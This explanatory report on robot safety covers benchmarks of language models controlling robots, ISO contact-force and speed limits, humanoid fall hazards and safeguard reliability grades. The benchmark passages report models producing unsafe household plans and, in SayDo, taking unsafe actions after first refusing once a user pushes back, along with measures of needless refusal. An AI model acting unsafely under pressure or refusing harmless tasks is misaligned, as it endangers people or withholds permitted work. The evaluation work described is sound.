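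Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, tested 13 models with EmbodyGuard, a benchmark of 942 written household scenarios. Some contain openly malicious commands, which the model should refuse. Others contain ordinary requests with a hidden hazard, such as toasting a sandwich that is still in a flammable wrapper. These matter because most household accidents don't begin with a harmful order. The model should accept such requests and plan safe steps, in this case removing the wrapper first. A program then executes the plan step by step and checks whether each action is possible and whether the plan reaches the safe goal.

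Twelve of the 13 models refused between 83 and 99 percent of the malicious commands, and all 13 accepted every ordinary one. The models were much worse at planning safely. The best, OpenAI's o1, produced a safe and workable plan in only 44.75 percent of the hidden-hazard cases. Its most common error, in 34 percent of cases, was to leave out a necessary step. Llama-3.2-3B refused 99 percent of malicious commands but produced no successful plans.

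The failure rates overstate the danger somewhat. The models had to write their plans in a formal planning language, and about 12 percent of o1's plans failed because of grammar errors. A robot that can't parse a plan stays still, which is usually harmless. Excluding those cases, o1 still failed in 43 percent of the scenarios.

A written answer can also differ from what the robot goes on to do. *SayDo* (2026) therefore scores models both on single written answers and while they control a simulated robot. Another language model scores the written answers. For the robot, the researchers score the state of the simulated world, where objects carry labels that follow them through the task. If the robot pours bleach into a glass, the glass counts as containing bleach, whatever the model wrote. The researchers also count unsafe actions the model takes after first refusing, when the user pushes back,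 and harmless tasks it fails to complete. Without that last measure, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

### From text to moving pictures

A robot has to recognise danger through its cameras, which is harder than recognising it in a written description. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference with ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark. Its 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos are based on injury reports from American hospitals. Another 164 images test whether a model respects a particular robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

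In the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely type of injury 92 percent of the time on average. They were less accurate at judging actions. The best score was 74 percent for predicting how an action would change the risk and 66 percent for predicting how severe the remaining danger would be. When the models watched videos instead of reading, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

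Models did worst on the images. When asked to point to the objects that a robot could safely lift, for instance, they chose at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. They made the most mistakes about the shape and type of the gripper, so a model may correctly identify heavy boxes as dangerous in general and still misjudge what the robot's gripper can hold.

Jindal and colleagues also asked models for the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, the sock-sorting arm moves almost 40 centimetres, and the truck at 50 kilometres per hour covers more than 10 metres. A robot's task is harder, because it must decide before the accident happens, whereas the model could study the whole clip. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot itself, generally scored lower.

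A small amount of training can raise these scores. After additional training on 200 examples, one of DeepMind's robotics models broke the physical limits less often than any of the major models in the comparison. But the researchers made those examples the same way as the test images, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that type of image. A regulator relying on such a benchmark would need test cases that developers had not seen.

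ASIMOV-Agentic, DeepMind's newest version of the benchmark, tests models that direct a robot through a longer job. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced it on 30 July 2026 with a new family of robot models, in which a reasoning model plans the job and passes each movement to a vision-language-action model. The benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts correctly whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Measuring all three is more useful than measuring refusal alone, since a robot that asks whether a pan is still hot may avoid an accident without refusing the job. The announcement gives no scores, so it does not yet show how well the models perform.

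*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports a related test in which the reasoning model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only when the area was clear.

### What a good score permits

A poor test score is more informative than a good one. If a model can't tell from a written description that a situation is dangerous, a developer has enough reason not to let it control a powerful robot arm. A good score shows that the model handled one set of test cases, usually without controlling a real robot. That can justify choosing the model over another and testing it further.

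An accuracy of 92 percent means an error in about one case in thirteen. A household robot that met one comparable hazard a day would misjudge about 28 a year. The true number could be lower, because the researchers deliberately chose unusual situations, or higher, because the 92 percent figure is for written descriptions. A misjudgement doesn't always cause an injury, particularly if limits on speed and force still protect people when the model is wrong. A good score therefore doesn't justify removing those limits.

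Google DeepMind is similarly cautious about its own models. Its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the reasoning model's uses and limits, reports significant gains on safety benchmarks but tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. That includes healthcare, transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, this rules out the delivery truck and most strong robots near people. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier model's ability to stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system."

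A score also describes a model, but permission to work has to cover a particular robot in a particular place. *ARC* (2026) is a proposal for governing deployed robots, unrelated to the risk classification framework of the same name. It argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because the benchmark doesn't certify a complete system or settle what a given robot may do at a given site.

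The benchmarks also have gaps in coverage. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), tests for embodied systems remain concentrated in household simulators, so they provide little evidence about safety in a warehouse or on a street. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes the lack of a benchmark that times a real robot's response from the first sign of danger to the completed intervention. Many existing tests would give a high score to a model that recognises every hazard one second too late.

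### From simulator to supervised trial

Each kind of test misses something, so a developer should use them all and leave those that could endanger people until last. The table gives one reasonable sequence. For the truck, the "empty room" would be a closed track.

| Stage | Who is near the robot | Evidence needed to leave the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nobody | Enough clean runs of each staged danger, with varied friction, loads and sensor faults; good scores for recognising danger; signs that the simulator matches real measurements |
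| Empty room | Nobody within reach; dummies take the place of people | Measured speeds, forces and stopping distances; an emergency stop that works with a full load; safe behaviour after a power loss; real results that agree with the simulated ones |
| Supervised trial | A few informed adults, and a supervisor who can stop the robot | Enough hours for the failure rate that people are willing to tolerate; a review of every intervention and near miss |

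The first gate should be fairly easy to pass, since an accident in an empty room damages only equipment. The developer still needs a way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on the learned model, and a barrier that keeps people out of reach. It would be a mistake to require near-certainty in the simulator's results at this point, because developers find its errors by testing the robot in the empty room.

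*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* follows such a sequence, with tests planned first in text, then in simulation, and then on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. The researchers have completed the text tests, with 40 sessions across four models, and a preliminary simulation reproduced the three main findings. They have not yet completed the physical trials. This agreement between text and simulation suggests that text tests can catch some faults in a model's judgement early, but it can't show whether the humanoid would stop in time.

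The second gate should be much stricter, because people come within reach of the robot for the first time. If the real arm drops wet mugs that it held in simulation, the developer should correct the simulator and repeat the staged dangers that involve gripping, because the 3,000 clean runs tested an arm that grips better than the real one. Dummies with force sensors can show what happens when somebody walks into the arm's path, but not how people behave near the robot, such as leaning over to see what it is doing. Only a trial with people can test that, and it should begin with adults who know the risks, at low speed and with light loads.

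A supervisor makes the trial safer but its results harder to interpret. If the supervisor stops the arm ten times in a month and nobody gets hurt, the record shows that the arm and the supervisor were safe together. To judge the arm alone, the developer should count every stop as a possible failure, or recreate the moment in simulation to see what the arm would have done next.

How long the trial should last depends on the worst harm the machine could do. For the sock arm, 300 shifts without a hard bump would show that hard bumps happen in fewer than about 1 percent of shifts, which may be good enough for a machine that can only bruise. For the truck, no supervised trial of practical length could show that fatal collisions are rare enough. Its developer would have to combine the trial with staged tests and dependable hardware safeguards, start with a few trucks on easy routes, and expand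 only as evidence from use supports it.

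## How fast and how hard may a robot move near people?

A robot that works near people needs limits on its movement that hold even when its learned model makes a mistake. Engineers set these limits in two main ways. Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people but keeps it too slow and weak to injure them. Speed and separation monitoring lets it move faster but stops it before anyone comes within reach. Step 1 of the illustrative ladder relies mainly on power and force limiting.

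Both methods come from factories. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the details in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO copied the contact limits unchanged into ISO 10218-2, its main standard for robot installations, in 2025. The new edition stopped calling robots themselves collaborative and uses the term only for applications, because the same arm may be safe with a foam gripper and dangerous with a screwdriver.

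### How much force a body can take

The limits set a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each of 12 body regions. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains where the numbers come from.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers slowly pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the readings, so about three quarters of the volunteers already felt pain at that pressure. The limits are therefore more lenient than the phrase "pain threshold" suggests, though pain normally begins before injury does.

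The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep any injury below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to rate accident injuries. A robot has to stay within both the force limits and the pressure limits. The pressure limits protect the skin from edges and corners, while the force limits protect deeper tissue from a padded arm that spreads its pressure widely.

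People can tolerate more force in a brief bump than when something traps them. For a contact shorter than half a second, the standard therefore doubles the limits for most of the body, but not for the skull, forehead or face.

### From force to speed

A robot's controller can't directly control how hard an unexpected collision will be, but it can control its speed beforehand. The standard converts one into the other:

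v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

- v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, in metres per second.
- F is the force limit for the body region, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of that region, in newtons per metre. The formula treats flesh as a spring.
- m_human is the effective mass of the body region, meaning how much of the body has to move when something hits it there, in kilograms.
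- m_robot is the effective mass of the robot at the point of contact, in kilograms.
- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two and is always smaller than either.

The formula follows from conservation of momentum and energy. When the robot hits someone, the flesh compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed, which is when the compression and the force peak. At that moment, the robot and the body part have together lost ½μv² of kinetic energy, and the compressed flesh has stored F²/(2k). Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the speed limit. Zanella and colleagues note that the limit is the same whether or not the robot then bounces off, because the force has already peaked.

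Take a blow to the chest. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the standard's values, which are a force limit of 140 newtons for a trapped chest, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 per metre) and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. For a brief impact, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kilograms, then

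μ = (40 × 15) ÷ (40 + 15) ≈ 10.9 kg

v = 280 ÷ √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s

A robot with an effective mass of 30 kilograms could move at about 0.43 metres per second. Doubling the mass lowers the limit by only a fifth, because the force of the impact also depends on how easily the person's body is pushed back. For a very heavy machine such as the delivery truck, the limit approaches 0.28 metres per second, or 1 kilometre per hour, and the pedestrian would still need room to move back.

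The same calculation gives very different speeds for other parts of the body:

| Body region | Force limit, trapped | Force limit, brief impact | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass | Top speed for a 15 kg robot, brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 | 4.4 kg | 0.18 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 60 | 75 kg | 0.30 m/s |
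| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 | 40 kg | 0.67 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |

A hand can take a fast blow because it is light and the robot pushes it aside. A lower leg can't move away as easily while someone is standing on it, so the standard treats it as having the mass of the whole body.

### Applying the formula to a real arm

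The standard estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it carries. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load therefore has an estimated effective mass of 15 kilograms. Zanella and colleagues warn that this estimate is often too cautious, but that in some postures the arm hits harder than estimated, so the speed limit is too high.

The sock-sorting arm has 3 kilograms of moving parts and a negligible load, so its effective mass is about 1.5 kilograms. The formula would allow it to hit a free hand or a chest at about 1.5 metres per second, three times its actual speed of half a metre per second. But the limit for a face is only 0.22 metres per second, so the arm could hit someone who bends over the table harder than the standard permits. DGUV advises keeping heads out of the robot's path, for instance by restricting how high the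 arm can reach, and says that the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

If the arm pins a hand to the table, the standard's formula uses the lower force limit of 140 newtons but still treats the hand as a 0.6-kilogram mass that can move away. This gives the sock arm a speed limit of 0.78 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues object that a pinned hand can't move, so μ should equal the robot's full effective mass. That lowers the limit to 0.42 metres per second, which the sock arm exceeds.

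Their physics is right, but a measurement can determine whether the arm is acceptable. DGUV tells assessors to fix the measuring device in place so it can't move away, like a pinned hand. DGUV allows a short peak of up to 280 newtons if the force then drops to 140 newtons or less. The formula predicts a peak of about 168 newtons for the sock arm. The arm would pass if its motors then stopped pushing, and fail if they kept pressing with more than 140 newtons.

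The robot's shape also matters. The limit for brief pressure on the breastbone is 240 newtons per square centimetre, so a corner of 0.25 square centimetres may press with only 60 newtons. That would cut the 15-kilogram robot's speed limit for the chest from 0.54 to about 0.11 metres per second. Rounded edges and padding let a robot work faster at the same level of risk. In collision tests with two commercial arms, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) found that the standard's formula predicted safe speeds for padded arms less accurately than a version that accounted for the padding.

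### What a learned model adds

A developer can enforce a speed limit on a learned model without changing the model. Zanella and colleagues describe "safety filters", programs that sit between the controller and the motors. If the model outputs a command to move at 1 metre per second and the limit is 0.2, the filter passes on the closest command that respects the limit. A fixed speed cap needs only the sensors in the robot's joints, so it still works when the vision system misidentifies a person as an object. Safety then depends critically on the reliability of the filter itself.

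Fixed limits make robots slow, however. Zanella and colleagues calculated speeds for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms. If the arm can't detect which body part it might hit, it must always move slowly enough for a collision with the face, which limits it to 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if it could trap somebody. If it could detect that it would only hit the chest, and that the person had room to move back, it could average about 1.5 metres per second. Developers therefore still have a commercial reason to rely on the cameras.

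Another way to raise the limit is to make the robot behave as if it were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that reduces the arm's effective mass by making it yield when something pushes on it. In their simulations, the arm moved faster and still met the standard's limits. But the arm's real mass is unchanged and will matter again if the controller fails, so reducing effective mass this way should not lower a robot's severity grade.

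A learned model also makes the tests harder to plan. DGUV's method assumes that an assessor can list the likely contacts along a known path and measure the worst ones, and it requires new measurements after a change of program or parts. A robot with a vision-language-action model may take a new path for every instruction, so its developer would have to measure the worst contact anywhere the arm can reach, at the highest speed the filter allows, with every tool the robot may pick up.

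### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring avoids the question of how hard a blow may be by preventing the blow. Sensors track how far away people are, and the robot must stop if the distance falls below a minimum. ISO/TS 15066 calculates this minimum as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example below is for a robot arm that moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to brake. The sensor figures are invented.

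| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person can walk before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor notices | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
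| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's position | 0.01 m |
| S_p | Minimum distance | 1.15 m |

The standard assumes that people walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second unless the sensors measure their real speed. In this example, the person's movement accounts for more than half of the required distance. If the arm moved twice as fast and braked just as hard, it would have to stay about 2.2 metres away.

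This method suits a warehouse aisle better than a small kitchen, where a robot that stops whenever someone comes within 1.15 metres would get little done. It also depends entirely on detecting people. A fast, heavy arm that fails to detect someone could kill them, whereas a force-limited arm would only bump them.

Developers can combine the two methods. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that most force-limited robots move slowly even when everyone is far away, because they are designed as if contact were always possible. Some researchers have therefore proposed that robots move fast when no one is nearby and slow to a speed at which contact is safe as someone approaches.

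Neither method would work for the delivery truck on an ordinary street. At 50 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of half a second and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the formula requires more than 27 metres between the truck and any pedestrian. Trucks routinely pass within a metre or two of people on the pavement. Road safety depends on predicting that those people will stay there, so the truck has to rely on perception and judgement for much of the safety that the arm gets from physical limits.

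### Lighter duties for weaker robots

ISO 10218-1:2025, the companion standard for the robot itself, contains a real example of a graded scheme. It sorts industrial robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, give the conditions for Class I, all of which a robot must meet:

| Property | Class I limit |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm's moving parts | 10 kg |
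| Highest speed the arm can reach | 250 mm/s |
| Highest force the arm can exert | 50 N |

All other robots are in Class II. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists the two classes and a test method for the force limit among the main changes in the published edition.

A robot arm's class depends on what it could do without its safety functions. The sock arm is light enough for Class I, but it moves at 500 millimetres per second, so it belongs in Class II. To get it into Class I, its maker would need motors or gears that can't move it faster than Class I allows, because a software speed limit doesn't count. The illustrative ladder uses the same rule for counting safeguards.

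In return, the circuits behind a Class I robot's safety functions need only meet performance level b, a lower grade of reliability than the d that Class II generally requires. The reasoning is that a weak robot can't do much damage even if its safeguard fails. A force of 50 newtons on the smallest contact area in the test, half a square centimetre, gives a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below the pain limit for every part of the body in DGUV's table.

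Class I doesn't guarantee that a blow to the head is harmless. The standard doesn't clearly define the 50-newton limit, so Ferraro and colleagues take it to mean sustained squeezing. In a collision, the arm's momentum also matters. According to the contact formula, an arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts that hits a face at 250 millimetres per second could exert a peak force of about 105 newtons, well over the 65-newton limit. Whoever installs the robot must still assess what it could hit and what it will hold. Ferraro and colleagues add that a high-risk application may need more reliable safeguards than a Class I arm comes with.

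### Knives and boiling water

A robot can obey every speed limit and still cause a serious injury if it holds a sharp tool, because the tool concentrates its force on a small area. Suppose an arm weak enough for Class I presses a kitchen knife against somebody's hand with 50 newtons, and the edge touches 0.01 square centimetres of skin. The pressure is 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, about 25 times the limit for the back of the hand.

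The pressure limits rule this out in principle, because assessors must consider the tool as well as the arm. SafeWork NSW's *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022), from the workplace regulator in New South Wales, Australia, gives an open blade as an example of a tool that makes shared work hazardous. It also warns that a drill may keep turning after an emergency stop halts the arm, and that an arm may accidentally throw a heavy object at someone outside its reach. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots, when she presented the 2016 specification, asked whether a robot with limited force is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife.

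Force and pressure limits don't cover harm from heat or chemicals, and slowing the robot down may not reduce that harm. A robot moving at 5 centimetres per second can pour a kettle of boiling water over a child without touching anyone. It can also hand someone the wrong medicine, mix bleach with an acid, or leave a pan of oil on a hot stove.

A factory can control these hazards by choosing the robot's tool and materials in advance, but a household robot with a general-purpose gripper can pick up whatever it can reach and hold. If it can open the cutlery drawer, its worst realistic accident is at least as bad as a knife wound, however weak its motors are. A Step 1 robot should therefore have physical limits on what it can pick up as well as on how it moves. The sock arm could have a gripper too shallow to hold a knife or kettle, or work in a room that contains neither. A robot that has to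 cook must handle such objects, so it belongs at Step 2 or higher.

The limits also leave out some people. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and a push that would only annoy them might knock over a frail 85-year-old, who could break a hip. DGUV says a contact must not knock the worker over, but the contact formula doesn't calculate whether it would. Zanella and colleagues identify another gap, which concerns long contacts such as carrying a table with a robot. The forces may stay below every limit and still strain someone's back over a day's work.

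ISO 10218-1 excludes household products, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public, according to ISO's official description of the standard, *Robotics* (2025). Anyone who applies its classes or limits to a home robot is using them outside the scope ISO set.

### When a stop causes a fall

Both methods rely on a stopped robot being safe. This is mostly true of an arm bolted to a table, provided it lets go of anyone it has trapped. But cutting the power to a two-legged humanoid may be the most dangerous thing a safety system can do, because the robot needs its motors to stay upright.

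The average humanoid in the IEEE study group's data weighs 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, it releases about 580 joules when it falls flat. Under the contact formula, a chest may absorb about 1.6 joules in a brief impact. Most of the energy of a fall would go into the floor and the robot's frame, but 1 percent of that energy would still exceed the limit for a chest.

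A humanoid therefore has a fall zone, the area it could hit if it toppled. A robot 1.7 metres tall can reach at least 1.7 metres in any direction, and further with its arms raised or a box in its hands. If the fall takes about a second, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second could be more than 3 metres away when the fall begins and still end up underneath the robot.

A better response to most faults is to enter a minimum-risk condition, the safest state a machine can reach when it cannot continue. A humanoid might put down its load, crouch or sit, and only then switch off its motors. This works if a camera is blocked or the network connection is lost, but not if the battery, the balance software or a leg motor fails, so a humanoid that can crouch still needs a clear fall zone or a frame to catch it. A wheeled base that stays upright without power would avoid this problem, but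 it couldn't climb stairs.

Existing standards don't deal with this properly. According to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

ISO is now writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ZDNet Korea reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation association A3, told a conference in early 2026 that the project began in May 2025 and aims for publication around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Franklin said the new hazards the standard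 must address include falls after a power loss. In June 2026, ISO's page *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed the standard as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements may still change.

Even the finished standard will leave gaps. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or shop. It will also exclude robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, although a humanoid falls just as hard when someone is driving it remotely. It won't cover dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

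### Is contact safety a solved problem?

Some writers on AI safety argue that engineers have already solved the problem of robots bumping into people, but that the decisions of the models that control robots have almost no safeguards. They therefore think more work on collisions would be misdirected, because a robot can move smoothly and gently while placing a soft toy on a hot stove.

The claim is most convincing for a light, fixed arm doing a known job among trained adults. Its installer can calculate a safe speed, measure the forces, round off the corners and enforce the resulting limits with a circuit that doesn't depend on the model. Disputes about trapped hands and effective mass remain, but they concern the size of the safety margin.

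The argument is much less convincing for the machines that the new models are supposed to control. No published ISO standard deals with an industrial humanoid that falls over, and the contact limits don't specify how hard a robot may bump a toddler. Even for a blow to the chest, the truck stays within the limits only up to about 1 kilometre per hour, far slower than walking pace. Research on these problems is also still active. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, including falls and hardware faults, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions. That supports the complaint that other topics are neglected, but it doesn't show that the physical safety problems are solved.

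The second half of the claim is closer to the truth. The best model that Son and colleagues tested produced a safe, workable plan in fewer than half of the household scenarios with a hidden hazard, and no speed limit would have corrected its other plans. But "unguarded" is too strong, because a developer can restrict a model's decisions without understanding how it makes them. A locked knife drawer, a gripper that can't lift a full kettle and a tap that never runs above 45°C all prevent some bad decisions from causing serious harm. These measures also make a household robot much less useful, which will tempt developers to trust the model's judgement before tests justify it.

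## How reliable must a safeguard be, and when does it need a backup?

A speed limit protects people only while the device that enforces it works. Enforcing the limit is a safety function, meaning a function of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Machinery standards already require safety functions to be more reliable where the possible harm is greater. ISO 13849, the main standard for machine controls, grades this reliability by performance level (PL), from a to e, with e the most reliable. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4.

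### From severity to a required grade

DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to ISO 13849, describes three questions that determine the required PL. How bad could the injury be? How often or how long are people exposed to the hazard? Could they still avoid the accident, for instance because the machine moves slowly? The standard arranges the answers in a decision tree called a risk graph:

| Injury | Exposure | Can the person avoid it? | Required PL |
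|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare and brief | Possibly | a |
| Slight | Rare and brief | Hardly | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Possibly | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Hardly | c |
| Serious | Rare and brief | Possibly | c |
| Serious | Rare and brief | Hardly | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Possibly | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Hardly | e |

A worse answer on exposure or avoidance raises the requirement by one grade, and a worse answer on severity raises it by two. Exposure and avoidance together therefore count as much as severity. For example, a machine that could kill people, but that they rarely go near and could step away from, needs the same PL as one that could only bruise them but is constantly close by and impossible to avoid.

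A robot arm that packs boxes beside a worker could break her forearm. ISO 13849 counts an injury as slight if it normally heals and as serious if it normally doesn't, and a clean fracture doesn't fit clearly into either category. IEC 62061, a related standard for machinery, lists broken limbs with lost fingers as irreversible, so "serious" is the safer choice. The worker reaches into the arm's space every few minutes, which counts as frequent. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second and she is half a metre away, she has half a second to react and can hardly avoid it. The graph gives PL e for this combination. If the arm moved at a quarter of that speed, she could probably pull back, and the graph would give PL d.

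Two assessors could easily disagree about this arm. One who called the fracture slight would arrive at c instead of e, and would accept a safeguard that fails up to 30 times as often. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), designers use the graph unless a standard for their type of product specifies the PL. ISO 10218 does so for most industrial robots, and generally requires d. Since 2015 assessors have also been able to lower the requirement by a grade if they can justify a low probability of the hazardous event. A low probability is hard to justify for a new learned model with no accident record.

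DGUV tells assessors to estimate the risk as if the machine had no protective measures yet, and the illustrative ladder follows nearly the same rule. The risk graph has only two grades of severity, so a lost finger, a death and twenty deaths all get the same grade. The graph can set how reliable a safeguard must be at Steps 1 to 3 reasonably well, but it can't show what more Step 4 should require.

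### What the grades mean

Each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means one dangerous failure every million hours, on average.

| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the worst permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | About 1 year |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | About 11 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | About 38 years |
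| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | About 114 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | About 1,140 years |
| None | 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | About 11,400 years |

A dangerous failure means that the safeguard won't work when somebody needs it. For the packing arm to injure a worker, the worker must also be in the way and the learned model must make a mistake. If the model rarely errs, a test may find the broken safeguard first, but if it errs every hour, the next error will probably reach the worker before anyone notices the fault. The same safeguard therefore gives less protection when the model is poor. The failure rates are also per machine, so a large fleet accumulates failures much faster.

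Engineers calculate a safety circuit's dangerous failure rate from data on its parts, rather than by running the circuit for a million hours before selling it. They add up the rates of all the parts from sensor to motor, because the whole function is lost if any part fails. Suppose a laser scanner fails dangerously at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety computer at 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the switch that cuts the power at 4 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d. Adding a second such switch, if the stop depended on both, would raise the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c.

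These calculations are less exact than they look. DGUV explains that the 2023 edition lets designers estimate the PL without reliability data when the makers of some mechanical and hydraulic parts have none. In the control logic of such a system, designers may assume each channel runs for ten years before it fails dangerously, but the result can't exceed PL c. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you* (2023), a critical presentation, lists this approach among the new edition's technical flaws.

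### How carmakers do it

The automotive standard ISO 26262 uses similar factors to assign one of four grades, from ASIL A to ASIL D (for "automotive safety integrity level"). Engineers score severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where a higher controllability score means the harm would be harder for the driver or others to prevent. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10 gives D, the strictest. A total below 7 requires only ordinary quality control.

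Suppose a fault makes the delivery truck drift slowly towards the pavement. It could kill a pedestrian (3) and could happen on any trip (4). An attentive driver would easily steer back (1), so the total is 8 and the grade is B. With nobody in the cab, controllability scores 3 and the grade rises to D. The driverless truck therefore needs far more dependable steering, although the fault could do the same harm with or without a driver.

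### When one channel isn't enough

ISO 13849 sorts designs into categories by how they behave when a part fails. A channel is a complete path from a sensor to the switch that stops the machine. A single channel without tests can reach performance level (PL) c at most. A single channel that tests itself can reach PL d, and PL e requires two channels.

Self-tests help because a failure that the machine detects in time is no longer dangerous. If a channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and its tests catch 95 percent of those failures, the rate of undetected failures is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. According to DGUV, a single tested channel must run its tests either at least 100 times as often as somebody needs the safety function, or each time the function is needed and fast enough to prevent harm. If the worker reaches towards the packing arm every three minutes, the first option requires a test at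 least every 1.8 seconds.

With a second channel, the robot can compare the two continuously. If one sensor detects a person at one metre and the other detects no one, the safety computer stops the arm without determining which is right. Either channel can also stop the arm alone, so a worker is still protected if the other fails.

A backup also brings more false alarms. If each channel stops the arm needlessly once in 500 hours, the pair will do so about once in 250 hours. Aircraft designers often use three channels and a majority vote to avoid this. A false stop costs a robot arm a few minutes of work, but it may make a two-legged humanoid fall on someone, so the humanoid's designers have more reason to pay for a third channel.

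### Failures with a shared cause

Two channels protect people much better than one only if they fail separately. Suppose each fails dangerously at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a test every 10 hours finds and repairs any failure. If the failures are independent, then

chance that one channel fails between tests = 10⁻⁵ × 10 = 10⁻⁴

chance that both fail between tests = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

rate of double failures = 10⁻⁸ ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

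That is one double failure in about 114,000 years. Now suppose that 5 percent of failures are common-cause failures, in which one event disables both channels. These happen at

0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is 500 times the independent rate. The second channel has made the system 20 times as reliable as a single channel, and not 10,000 times. The table shows what happens if the designer changes one thing at a time. The PL column considers only the failure rate.

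| Design | Independent double failures per hour | Shared failures per hour | PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | – | a |
| Two channels, 5% shared, tests every 10 hours | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| The same with tests every hour | 0.09 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
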